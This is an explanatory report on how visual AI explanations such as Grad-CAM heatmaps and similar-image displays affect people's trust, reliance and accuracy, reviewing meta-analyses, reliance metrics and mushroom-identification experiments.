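# Why the effects of visual AI explanations on trust and decisions differ across studies

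## What visual explanations are and what the experiments measure

A visual explanation is a picture or chart that shows which parts of the input, or which earlier examples, lay behind an AI's answer. For photographs and scans, it is usually a heatmap over the image. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) uses a typical setup. In one example, participants see a photograph that an image classifier has labelled "lorikeet" (a kind of small parrot), along with a confidence score and a heatmap marking the pixels that counted for that label. They click Yes or No to indicate whether the label is right. Here it is wrong, so anyone who clicks Yes has accepted a wrong label with the explanation in view.

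Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) build such displays because a modern image classifier consists of millions of numbers that nobody can read as reasons for its answers. They hope that people who see where the classifier found its evidence will catch its wrong answers and accept its correct ones. Many experiments have tested whether people do this. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies on image heatmaps alone.

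### How Grad-CAM produces a heatmap

Such a heatmap is called a saliency map, a visual explanation that marks the parts of an image that most affected the AI's answer. A popular way to make one is Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). It works on convolutional neural networks, classifiers that pass an image through a stack of layers, each of which responds to patterns in the output of the layer before it. The last of these layers produces a set of feature maps. Each feature map is a coarse grid of numbers (14 by 14 in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used) that shows how strongly one learned pattern, such as a beak shape, is present at each place in the image.

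The method then runs as follows.

1. The network processes the image and produces a score for every class. Someone picks the class to explain, usually the predicted one. Call its score $y$.
2. For each cell of each feature map, Grad-CAM computes a gradient, which is the rate at which $y$ would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly.
3. It averages the gradients over all the cells of a map. That gives one weight per feature map, $\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$, where $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map and $Z$ the number of cells.
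4. It multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the maps up cell by cell, and sets every negative total to zero: $L = \max(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$.
5. The software enlarges the small grid to the size of the image and colours it in.

Suppose there were only two feature maps, with weights 0.5 and −0.2. A cell with the values 4 and 3 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 and lights up. A cell with the values 1 and 5 gets 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.5, which is set to zero, so the cell stays dark. Selvaraju and colleagues discard the negative cells because they probably belong to another class, such as the dog next to the cat.

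The way these maps are built limits them in two ways. A grid of 196 cells can pick out the cat but is too coarse to pick out the stripes that make it a tiger cat. A saliency map also shows where in the image the evidence was but not how the network used it, a limit that Müller stresses. If the map highlights a bird's head, the network may have used the colour of the beak or the shape of the eye, and the user has to guess which.

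The map also may not accurately show which regions matter to the network. Occlusion, an older and slower way to find these regions, covers the image patch by patch and records how far the class score changes. When Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254, which was higher than for the rival methods in their test (0.168 to 0.220) but still low. The two methods answer roughly the same question, yet they rank the regions of an image in only loosely similar order.

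Saliency maps can nonetheless expose a bad classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on images from a search engine, and it reached 82% accuracy on new images. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and 78% of the doctor pictures showed men while 93% of the nurse pictures showed women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy rose to 90%. Inspecting heatmaps for this purpose is an AI-focused task, in which a person predicts what the AI will do or judges whether it is sound. In an image-focused task, the person judges what the image shows. The lorikeet question involves both, since the person judges the classifier's label by judging the bird.

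### Bar charts and similar images

A feature bar chart shows how much each named input affected an AI's output, much as a heatmap does for pixels. If an AI scores a loan application, the explanation method gives each input (income, existing debt, years in the job) a number for how far it pushed the score up or down, and the chart draws one bar per input. LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods of this kind, and *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) still names them as standard examples. In text, the same numbers can appear as highlights on words. Readers already know what "income" means, whereas they have to interpret a highlighted patch of pixels in a heatmap.

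Similar-image displays show training images for the user to compare with the input, instead of marking a region of it. In the version that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the software takes the predicted class, such as "lorikeet", and finds the three training images of that class closest to the input, measured by the distance between the images' values in the network's last convolutional layer. In *PCNN* (2023), a bird-identification study, users see the AI's guess and its confidence, photographs of birds from the training set, and the question "Is this bird a Painted Bunting?" Someone who has never heard of a painted bunting can at least see whether the birds look alike, and a heatmap over the original photograph would not help with that.

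Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, classifies heatmaps and bar charts as feature attribution and similar images as example-based explanation. Another type, the counterfactual, shows a small change to the input that would have changed the AI's answer.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude that they can depend on the AI when something is at risk. Researchers can't observe an attitude, so they ask people about it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) had participants rate four statements on a seven-point scale, including "I think I can trust the AI".

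Reliance is the behaviour of following the AI's advice, whether or not the person reports trusting it. In an example from Schemmer and colleagues, a customer distrusts the bank's adviser but still concludes that the advice is the best option available. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, complained that researchers often used one word for both trust and reliance. Lai and Tan (2019) used "trust" to mean the percentage of cases in which participants followed the machine, while Cheng and colleagues (2019) used it to mean a questionnaire score. More recent work tends to separate the two concepts more strictly. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), for instance, distinguishes the willingness to be vulnerable to another party from acting on that party's advice.

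Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. More reliance is not always an improvement, because the advice may be wrong.

These definitions don't settle how to count every case. If a radiologist sees a scan and the AI's wrong answer, then gives the same wrong answer, the AI may have misled her, or she may have got it wrong anyway. To find out which, Schemmer and colleagues ask for one decision before the advice appears and another after it. The first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible sequences. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) sets out these sequences for the different ways of counting.

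| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Label from the final decision alone | Label that also uses the first decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | overreliance | not counted |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | not counted |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance | underreliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | correct AI reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance | overreliance |
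| right | wrong | right | appropriate | correct self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | underreliance | not counted |
| right | right | right | appropriate | not counted |

The radiologist is in the top row if her first answer was already wrong. Half the sequences drop out under the stricter count, because in those the advice and the first decision were both right or both wrong, and the outcome says little about whether she can tell good advice from bad. Two ratios summarise the other half:

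- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, among those where the person was first wrong and the AI was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the person stays with the right answer, among those where the person was first right and the AI was wrong.

Suppose a person decides 100 yes-or-no cases, answering each one before and after seeing the AI's answer. In 30 cases, her first answer is wrong and the AI is right. She switches in 18 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 18/30 = 0.6, and the other 12 are underreliance. In 10 cases, her first answer is right and the AI is wrong. She keeps her answer in 4 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 4/10 = 0.4, and the other 6 are overreliance. A person who always followed the AI would score 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and a person who always ignored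 it would score 0 and 1, so either number alone is a poor measure of how well someone uses the AI's advice.

In the other 60 cases, she and the AI agreed from the start. If both were right in 55 of them and she kept those answers, she would have had 55 + 10 = 65 right answers alone and 55 + 18 + 4 = 77 with advice. The AI alone would have had 55 + 30 = 85. The advice would therefore have given her 12 more right answers, but she would have had another 8 if she had accepted the AI's answer every time. Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only for a level of reliance at which the person and AI together do better than either does alone, and hers does not meet that standard. This report uses the more common case-by-case definition below.

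Researchers quickly adopted the two ratios. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 measured relative AI reliance and 9 measured relative self-reliance. The accuracy of the final decision was still the most common measure, used in 16 experiments.

### The usual experiment

Most experiments in this field randomly assign participants to groups that see the same kind of cases with the same kind of AI advice, but only some groups also get an explanation. The explanation effect is the difference in outcome between people who get the advice with an explanation and people who get it without one. Some studies also have a group with no AI, but comparing the explanation group with that group measures the combined effect of the advice and the explanation.

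Nguyen and colleagues ran the design with 320 lay participants. Each person saw only one kind of display: the label and confidence score alone, one of several heatmaps, or three similar images. Participants answered five practice questions with feedback, then 40 test questions, ten of which were easy attention checks. They answered each question once, with the advice already on screen, so the two ratios cannot be computed and the outcome measure is accuracy.

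In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, the 200 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first unaided and then again after seeing the AI's verdict. One group also saw the words that had influenced the verdict, highlighted to show how strongly and in which direction each had influenced it.

In both experiments the researchers decided how often the AI would be wrong. The classifier that Schemmer and colleagues used was right 86% of the time, but they picked the 16 reviews so that its advice was wrong on eight of them. Nguyen and colleagues drew their images from a pool in which the classifier had mislabelled two out of three, though its normal accuracy was about 73%. There is good reason to include more errors, because if the AI errs in one case out of twenty, a short experiment contains almost no opportunity for overreliance. But the error rate, the share of cases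 in which the AI's advice is wrong, can then be far higher in the experiment than in use.

Outcomes come in different units. One study reports percentage points of accuracy, another reports points on a seven-point trust scale. To compare them, researchers use the standardised mean difference, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread between individuals):

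$$d = \frac{M_{\text{with explanation}} - M_{\text{without explanation}}}{SD}$$

In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues with everyday photographs, participants who saw similar images averaged 76.08% correct (standard deviation 5.86), and those who saw only the confidence score averaged 72.44% (standard deviation 8.25). If the groups are about equal in size, the combined standard deviation is 7.2. Dividing the 3.64-point difference by it gives a $d$ of about 0.5, which is a noticeable difference. In the hotel-review experiment, the average trust rating was 4.40 with highlighted words and 4.45 without, with a standard deviation of about 1.2, so $d$ is −0.04, which is practically nothing. This puts both results on one scale, but the first still measures accuracy and the second an attitude.

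### Moderators and mediators

A moderator is a condition that changes the size or direction of an effect. Suppose a heatmap raised accuracy by 4 points among novices and lowered it by 1 point among experts. Expertise would then be a moderator of the explanation effect. Statistically, the test is for an interaction. Researchers fit a model such as

$$\text{outcome} = b_0 + b_1 E + b_2 M + b_3 (E \times M)$$

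in which $E$ is 1 for people who get the explanation and 0 for the rest, and $M$ is the suspected moderator. The explanation effect is then $b_1 + b_3 M$. If $b_3$ is zero, the effect is the same at every level of $M$. With novices as 0 and experts as 1, the invented example has $b_1 = 4$ and $b_3 = -5$.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested explanations that a language model had written to accompany seven kinds of XAI chart. For each suspected moderator, the researchers compared a statistical model that included the interaction term with one that left it out. How often participants already used XAI tools changed the effect of the explanations on their trust ratings. The researchers could not cleanly test whether the kind of chart also mattered, because each scenario came with only one kind, so any difference between charts could have been a difference between scenarios.

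A mediator is a step through which an effect runs. Schemmer and colleagues treated trust as a mediator, hypothesising that an explanation raises trust and that higher trust then makes people follow the advice more often. They modelled self-confidence as a second mediator. Timing is the simplest way to tell mediators from moderators. The AI's error rate and the user's training are in place before the explanation appears, so they can moderate its effect. The trust that an explanation produces comes afterwards and can only mediate, although trust from earlier experience could be a moderator. Evidence for mediators is usually weaker because researchers can assign explanations at random but cannot assign the trust that follows.

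The experiments have not converged on an answer, even with random assignment, a control group and a common scale. Haag describes findings that point in opposite directions, and Müller found the same within the much narrower field of saliency maps for images. Some of this variation must be due to chance, because small groups of people differ randomly. Some could arise because studies measure different outcomes or use different comparison groups, in which case they do not really contradict each other. Any remaining variation must come from conditions that change the effect, such as the task, the AI's error rate, the severity of harm from a wrong decision, the quality of the explanation, the images or the people. Studies tend to differ in several of these conditions at once, which makes it hard to tell which ones matter.

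## How much the results vary, and how much of that is chance

Chance alone would make experiments on explanations appear to disagree, even if every explanation had exactly the same effect. Suppose that heatmaps always raised accuracy by 0.2 standard deviations, and that many teams each tested this with two groups of 40 people. Because the groups would differ by chance, each team's estimate would typically miss the true value by about 0.22 (the standard error), which is more than the effect itself. Only about 15% of the teams would find a statistically significant benefit, meaning one so large that chance alone would rarely produce it. Nearly all the others would report no effect, and almost one team in five would see slightly lower accuracy with the heatmap than without it.

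Meta-analysis is the usual way to tell chance differences between studies from real ones. It averages the estimates of many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and compares their spread with the spread that chance alone would produce. The excess is called heterogeneity, the variation in true effects between studies. Haag did this for the effect of explanations on the accuracy of people's decisions, using three times as many articles as the only earlier meta-analysis he knew of.

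### Which experiments went into the average

Haag searched three databases, followed the citations of the relevant articles in both directions, and ended up with 27 articles reporting 33 studies. To get in, an experiment had to meet these conditions:

- It had a control group that got either no support or AI advice without an explanation.
- Different people were in the different groups, because people who do the task twice learn from the first round.
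- Each decision was simply right or wrong, or the researchers gave enough information to score it that way.
- The explanation appeared during the task and not afterwards.
- The article, its authors or another source supplied a standard deviation. Eight sets of authors never answered his emails.

He also left out experiments in which people had to predict the AI's output, so the pool has no evidence on that kind of AI-focused task.

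In other respects the pool is very mixed, combining heatmaps with highlighted words, bar charts, decision rules, counterfactuals and similar examples. Going by the task descriptions in the appendix, only eight of the 27 articles used photographs, and three of them used the same task, judging whether mushrooms are edible. In the other 19, people did tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews or predicting whether a borrower would repay a loan. There is no separate average for images, so the figures below describe explanations in general, and visual explanations could do better or worse.

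True effects also probably vary more across the whole literature than across Haag's pool. When a study had varied the quality of the AI or of the explanation, he sometimes kept only the more ordinary conditions, to reduce heterogeneity. He dropped the least accurate AI from one study, randomly generated explanations from two, and cases unlike the AI's training data from another. This makes the average easier to interpret, but it also removes some of the conditions most likely to change the effect.

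### A large effect of support and a small effect of explanation

The table gives the main results as standardised mean differences. There are more estimates than studies because one experiment often tested several explanations.

| Comparison | Estimates | Average difference (95% interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with explanation, against no support | 38 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 86% |
| The same, without three influential estimates | 35 | 0.40 (0.21 to 0.60) | 84% |
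| Advice with explanation, against advice alone | 68 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 50% |
| The same, without five influential estimates | 63 | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.16) | 15% |
| Against advice alone, without studies at high risk of bias | 59 | 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15) | 53% |

Only the comparison with advice alone isolates the effect of the explanation, and the average effect there is 0.09 standard deviations. In the experiment with everyday photographs by Nguyen and colleagues, where the standard deviation was about 7.2 percentage points, that would equal about two thirds of a percentage point of accuracy. The 95% interval, which shows how precisely the average is estimated, only just excludes zero.

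The earlier meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), drew on nine articles. According to Haag, it also found a small benefit over advice alone, but the benefit was not statistically significant, which he attributes to the small number of articles. Müller points out that the meta-analysis included at most three studies of image classification.

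An experiment on text also supports this. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people follow the AI more often without making them more accurate on average. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), examines when combining people and AI helps at all, which is a broader question than whether an explanation adds anything to the advice.

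### What I² measures

An average of 0.09 could mean that explanations help a little everywhere, or that they help a lot in some settings and do harm in others. To see which, start with a statistic called $Q$. Take each estimate's distance from the average, square it, divide it by the variance that sampling error would give that estimate, and add up the results. If luck were the only source of disagreement, $Q$ would come out near the number of estimates minus one. For the 68 comparisons with advice alone that would be 67, and Haag found 133.48. I² is the excess as a share of the total:

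$$I^2 = \frac{Q - (k-1)}{Q} = \frac{133.48 - 67}{133.48} \approx 50\%$$

where $k$ is the number of estimates. So roughly half of the variance among the measured explanation effects is what sampling error alone would produce, and the other half is heterogeneity. A good deal of the apparent conflict in this literature is therefore just noise from small groups.

I² is easy to misread because it measures the share of the variation in results that comes from true differences between studies, not the size of those differences. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.22 and sampling error adds another 0.22 to each estimate. I² is then 50%. If the same teams repeat their experiments with four times as many people, sampling error falls to 0.11 and I² rises to 80%, even though the true effects vary as much as before. Someone deciding whether to put heatmaps into a product needs to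 know the standard deviation of the true effects, which is still 0.22.

### How far the true effects could spread

A prediction interval shows how much the true effect varies between settings by giving the range in which the true effect of a new, similar study would probably fall. The 95% interval around the average covers only the plausible values of that average. Adding studies narrows the interval around the average, but it can't make the prediction interval narrower than the real variation between settings.

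The rough calculation below uses the published figures, but it is this report's own, not Haag's. It assumes that all 68 estimates are independent and equally precise, which they are not.

1. The interval for the average runs from 0.01 to 0.16. Half its width is 0.075, and half of that, 0.0375, is roughly the standard error of the average.
2. The squared standard error of an average of 68 equal estimates is the variance of a single estimate divided by 68. The variance of a single estimate is therefore about 68 × 0.0375² ≈ 0.096.
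3. I² is 50%, so half of this variance, 0.048, is heterogeneity. Its square root, 0.22, is the standard deviation of the true effects.
4. The prediction interval is the average plus or minus about two standard deviations, with a small addition because the average is itself uncertain: 0.09 ± 2 × √(0.048 + 0.0375²), or about −0.35 to 0.53.

Converted to accuracy in the photograph experiment, this range runs from a loss of 2.5 percentage points to a gain of 3.8. On these figures, a designer who adds an explanation to an AI's advice can expect a small gain on average, but if the true effects follow a bell curve, there is perhaps a one-in-three chance that the explanation will make people's decisions slightly worse.

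Five influential estimates account for much of the variation. Haag flagged them because they lay unusually far from the average, given their precision. When he removed them, I² dropped to 15%, and chance could explain the remaining variation ($Q$ = 73.30, where chance alone would give about 62). The average hardly moved, so the five must have included both unusually good and unusually bad results. Repeating the rough calculation on the other 63 estimates gives a standard deviation of about 0.09 and a prediction interval of about −0.1 to 0.3. In that case, explanations would have very little effect almost everywhere, and the disagreement between studies would be due to a handful of experimental conditions.

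That second interval is probably too narrow, though, because removing the most extreme values makes any set of numbers look more alike. Even if the true effects followed a bell curve, this test would flag about three of the 68 estimates, so five is not many more than expected. The flagged results aren't necessarily mistakes, either. Haag thinks they probably reflect differences in context between studies, and if he is right, they are exactly what a theory of when explanations work has to explain. The right interval is probably somewhere between the two in width. Either way, most of the evidence for real variation comes from a few conditions, and it would be rash to build an elaborate theory on them.

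In the comparison with no support, by contrast, removing the three influential estimates leaves I² at 84%, so the variation is spread across the whole set. This is not surprising, since the advice itself helps much more in some tasks than in others. The 86% is therefore not evidence that *explanations* work very differently from study to study.

### Weaker studies report larger effects

Study quality could also make results differ. Haag rated the 33 studies with RoB 2, a checklist for randomised trials that covers group assignment, departures from the planned treatment, missing data, measurement and selective reporting. He rated 17 studies at low risk of bias, 12 as raising some concerns and 4 at high risk. The most common problem was too little detail about how researchers assigned participants to groups. Some researchers had also excluded participants after assigning them, which can upset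 the balance that random assignment creates.

The explanation effect was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. The difference between the three groups was statistically significant (p = 0.02). The estimate from the low-risk studies is close to zero, with a 95% interval of −0.04 to 0.14. Without the high-risk studies, the overall average drops to 0.07 and its interval includes zero.

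This gradient is uncertain for several reasons. The high-risk group has only four studies, with nine estimates between them, and these may differ from the others in their tasks as well as their quality. For the middle group, the article reports a p-value of 0.02 and an interval of −0.04 to 0.25. One of these is probably an error, because an interval that includes zero is inconsistent with such a low p-value. The ratings are also somewhat lenient, because Haag counted a study as low-risk if its only fault was the lack of a plan registered in advance. In the comparison with no support, the pattern was reversed, with 0.62 for low-risk studies and 0.37 for those with some concerns, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

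Still, the direction is what one would expect if loose methods inflate results, which suggests that even 0.09 is too high. But the results vary about as much without the high-risk studies (I² = 53%) as with them (I² = 50%), so loose methods do not explain the variation.

Publication bias could distort the average in a similar way. If researchers leave disappointing results unpublished, the published small studies will tend to show larger effects than the big ones, since a small study needs a large effect to reach significance. Egger's test checks whether less precise estimates are systematically higher, and Haag found no sign of this (p = 0.52). However, the test would miss a bias that affected small and large studies equally.

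### No clear winner among types of explanation

Haag concludes that the type of explanation alone does not account for the remaining variation, and suggests that how well an explanation fits the task matters more. Relative to advice alone, the average effect was 0.11 for feature attribution (heatmaps, bar charts and highlighted words), 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the effect of feature attribution was statistically significant, and chance could easily produce differences this large between the three types (p = 0.49).

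His conclusion is reasonable, but the data are also consistent with real differences between types. The interval for similar examples runs from −0.14 to 0.27, so they could be clearly better or clearly worse than feature attribution. The categories are also coarse. A heatmap over a bird and a highlighted word in a hotel review both count as feature attribution, although readers have to interpret them quite differently. He also could not test the AI's accuracy and several other possible moderators, because too few studies reported what he needed or the studies were too alike.

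### Why counting results misleads

Müller's 2024 review is the broadest source on saliency maps, but it does not calculate an average. She searched four databases in February 2024 for studies that measured human performance and included 68 studies from 52 publications. Unlike Haag, she included AI-focused tasks, which made up more than half of the studies, and set no minimum standard for sample size or statistics. Grad-CAM was by far the most common method (57.4% of studies), and most participants were laypeople.

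Of the 68 studies, 47 compared saliency maps with a no-explanation baseline. Of these, 26 (55.3%) reported at least one benefit, 14 (29.8%) at least one negative effect and 33 (70.2%) at least one null effect. The percentages add up to more than 100 because many studies reported more than one kind of result.

These figures show almost twice as many benefits as costs, but drawing conclusions from such a tally, which statisticians call vote counting, is unreliable. It ignores the size of the effects, so a gain of one percentage point counts as much as a gain of twenty. Vote counting also treats "not statistically significant" as "no effect". In the example at the start of this section, every experiment had a real benefit, yet about 85% of the teams would have been counted as finding none. More small studies would make such a count worse, because they would mostly add null results.

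Studies that measure many things have the opposite problem, because they are more likely to find an effect by chance. Suppose a saliency map has no effect, and a researcher makes ten independent comparisons between people with and without it, across different images and outcomes. At the usual threshold, there is about a 40% chance that at least one comparison will look significant, and the study then counts as a benefit or a cost. Müller warns of a similar problem, that a study with an overall benefit and a cost in a single condition counts equally toward both columns. She says the percentages should not be overinterpreted, and for that reason considers adding up the results not very informative.

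Only 52.9% of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of how people performed, and that figure includes studies that only stated in words whether a difference was significant. In the rest, a "benefit" may be only a higher average in one group, and when groups are small, the two averages will nearly always differ by chance. Readers can't tell from the published results of those studies how much of the disagreement is due to chance.

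Researchers have reported both gains and losses from saliency maps, and null results are common. These counts are consistent with an average effect near zero and some real spread around it, which is what Haag found two years later in a mostly different set of studies with better statistics. The counts aren't enough to estimate how large the spread is for saliency maps. Müller used the studies mainly to look for conditions under which the maps help, and found more benefits in AI-focused tasks than in image-focused ones.

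The two reviews seem to disagree on whether the type of explanation matters. In 25 of the studies that Müller collected, researchers compared plain saliency maps with extended versions or with other types of explanation, and the plain maps did worse in 76% of them. Haag found no reliable difference between types. Part of the reason may be that many of the alternatives in Müller's 2024 review were improved or combined saliency maps, which Haag's scheme does not treat as separate types. Researchers who have built a new method also have an incentive to choose a test on which it does well, and this may have influenced the comparisons. In about half of the publications, the user study was an add-on meant to evaluate a technical innovation, and the plain saliency map may have been the baseline.

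### Explanations and trust

In the largest synthesis of studies on trust, *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) selected 90 studies from 1,305 search results published between 2017 and 2024. They found an average correlation of 0.196 (95% interval 0.174 to 0.218) between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it. Squaring the correlation shows that about 4% of the variation in trust is associated with explainability. They call this relationship "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others, but it is weak by the scale they cite.

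The true effects on trust seem to vary about as much as those on accuracy, although I² was much higher, at 78%. Atf and Lewis give a between-study variance of 0.009, so the standard deviation of the true correlations is about 0.095. If all the studies had compared two equal groups, this would equal a standard deviation of about 0.20 in standardised mean differences, slightly less than the 0.22 for accuracy. I² is higher because the trust studies were larger, so sampling error made up a smaller part of the total variation. The precision of the average implies roughly 400 people per study.

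Repeating this report's own rough calculation gives a range of about 0 to 0.4 for the true correlation in a new study. On this evidence, explainability and trust are nearly always positively correlated, at least slightly, whereas explanations can easily reduce accuracy.

These figures are much less reliable than those for accuracy. The article gives the main correlation as 0.196 in one place and 0.194 in another, with very different test statistics (17.1 and 7.7). The two correlations are practically the same, but the discrepancies cast some doubt on the rest of the calculation. Atf and Lewis also state that 30 of the 90 studies measured trust by qualitative methods such as interviews and observation, and it is unclear how those produced a correlation. They concluded that publication bias was minimal because their funnel plot, a graph of each study's result against its precision, was symmetrical.

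The bigger problem is that a correlation from a survey does not measure the effect of an explanation. The selection criteria required statistics such as correlation coefficients and reliability scores, but not a control group that got the same advice without an explanation. People who like a system may rate it as both easier to understand and more trustworthy, and that alone would produce a positive correlation even if the explanations had no effect.

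## How the choice of outcome and comparison group changes the result

Two experiments on the same kind of explanation can report different results without contradicting each other, because they may have measured different outcomes. In the student thesis *Investigating the Temporal Aspects of AI Explanations*, participants judged images with the help of an AI's suggestions, partly under time pressure. Visual explanations made them faster, raised their trust and led them to follow more of the suggestions, but they did not give more correct answers. The same explanations would have looked helpful if the study had measured only speed or trust, but would have shown no benefit if it had measured only accuracy. They could even have looked harmful, because participants also followed more of the suggestions in which the AI had missed something in the image.

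### Trust ratings

Trust ratings measure how people feel about an AI. They are useful for studying whether people will accept it, but they are a poor guide to what people will do with a particular piece of advice. Scharowski and colleagues cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) in which people rated some automated decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task also affect reliance.

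Some of the apparent conflict between studies arises because they measure trust differently. Lai and Tan counted how often people followed the machine, and reported that heatmaps and examples of similar cases increased trust. Cheng and colleagues used a questionnaire, and reported that revealing the workings of a university admissions algorithm did not. Both findings can be true, since people may follow an AI more often without rating it any higher. Participants in the admissions study did understand the algorithm better, so its result would have been positive if the outcome had been understanding rather than trust.

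It is also unclear whether a rise or a fall in trust counts as an improvement. An explanation may expose a fault in the AI, and someone who then trusts the AI less has used the explanation well. Yet Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) describe a widespread assumption that explaining an AI makes people trust it more. In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, they suggest treating trust and distrust as two separate attitudes, so that a person can expect an AI to be useful and still watch it for errors. A single scale from low to high trust cannot record that combination. The proposal is plausible, but they concede that researchers have rarely tested it.

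An average trust rating can also hide changes that cancel out. Suppose people rate their trust in an AI at 5 out of 7 for every case. With a heatmap, they rate it 6 when the AI is right and 4 when it is wrong. If the AI is wrong half the time, the average is still 5, so the study would report no effect on trust even though people had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

### Agreement with the AI and accuracy

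Agreement is the share of decisions that match the AI's advice, and switching is the share that people change after seeing that advice. Each appears in eight of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Neither measures whether people were right to agree or switch.

Suppose an AI gives advice on 100 yes-or-no cases and is wrong in 20 of them. Without an explanation, people follow 80% of the advice, whether it is right or wrong. With a heatmap, they follow 90%.

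- Agreement rises from 80% to 90%.
- Accuracy rises from 68% (64 correct answers accepted and 4 wrong ones rejected) to 74% (72 accepted and 2 rejected).
- Overreliance rises from 16 of the 20 wrong answers to 18.

The heatmap has only made people more likely to follow the advice, without helping them tell right advice from wrong, and most of the advice happened to be right. Researchers could truthfully report these data as showing more trust (in Lai and Tan's sense), better decisions or more overreliance.

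Accuracy is the outcome closest to what most users want from an AI adviser, but it doesn't measure how people reached their answers. It also weights all mistakes equally, so leaving an edible mushroom in the forest counts the same as eating a poisonous one.

The way researchers express accuracy also affects how large a result sounds. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) compared AI advice with and without heatmaps in two experiments with experts, one in manufacturing and one with radiologists who made 5,650 assessments of chest X-rays. Explanations improved performance, and in manufacturing they cut the median error rate to a fifth of its level with AI advice alone. This is one of the clearest positive results in the field. A "five-fold decrease" in errors could be a fall from 50% to 10%, which raises accuracy by 40 percentage points, or from 5% to 1%, which raises it by only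 four.

### Confidence and time

Confidence ratings show how sure people are of their own answers, and are hard to interpret without knowing whether those answers were right. Kim and colleagues (2022) found that explanations such as Grad-CAM made people more confident but did not consistently help them tell the AI's correct predictions from its wrong ones. People who feel surer of a wrong answer have less reason to check it. A fall in confidence is also ambiguous, since it may reflect healthy doubt or a confusing display.

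Response time is also hard to interpret. People may slow down because they are thinking carefully or because they cannot make sense of the heatmap, and they may speed up because the explanation is clear or because they have stopped checking. In the student thesis, responses got faster and compliance rose without any gain in accuracy, which suggests that people were checking less rather than understanding better.

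The time people spend on the explanation itself is more informative. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found that participants in their online study often spent little time on the explanation and did not always consider it in detail. An experiment like this measures the effect of *offering* an explanation, which is what a company needs to know when deciding whether to add one. But if the experiment finds no effect, we can't tell whether the explanation was useless or people hardly looked at it.

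### Three experiments on picking mushrooms

A team of computer scientists and psychologists in Linz, Austria, measured both trust and decisions in a series of experiments on mushroom picking, where a real-life mistake can be fatal. The team describes the task in *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*. They trained a standard image classifier on mushroom photographs and presented its output as an invented phone app called Forestly. The plain version listed the most likely species, the probability and edibility of each, and an overall edibility score. The other version added two visual explanations, a Grad-CAM heatmap and similar images.

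The team ran the first experiment online with 410 people, before the festival study of 2021. In a 2 × 2 design, half the participants read a short introduction to how the AI worked, and some people in each half got the explanations while the others got the plain app. For each photograph, participants said whether the mushroom was edible and whether they would pick it, and then rated their trust in the app. The researchers chose only species with lookalikes and included both correct and wrong predictions.

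People who saw the explanations made significantly more correct decisions. The introduction to AI had no significant effect, so general knowledge of how the system worked did not replace an explanation of the individual prediction. The explanations also affected trust ratings and measures of app acceptance.

The second experiment in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023) took place at the Ars Electronica Festival in Linz. Visitors walked through an artificial indoor forest looking for ten model mushrooms. They scanned a code on each one with a tablet, saw the Forestly screen, and decided whether to pick the mushroom for a stew. The results cover 328 visitors and exclude another 138 who had played together, such as parents with children, or had not finished. The researchers dropped the introduction to AI because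 it had not worked.

At the festival, people with explanations again did better at judging edibility and deciding what to pick, but the explanations had no significant effect on trust or acceptance. Researchers using only questionnaires would have found an effect online but none at the festival. They might have concluded that explanations work in one setting but not the other, even though decisions improved in both.

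The team concluded that some of the project's effects "might have been false positives or tied to very specific study conditions", and both are plausible reasons why the result for trust did not hold up. The researchers measured several attitudes in the first experiment, which raised the chance of a false positive. The festival study also differed from that experiment in many ways. *Advancing Human-AI Research*, the abstract of a talk about the project, calls it a "conceptual replication", which means a test of the same idea with a different procedure. Visitors playing a game in a forest at an art festival may have based their trust more on the whole experience than on the app.

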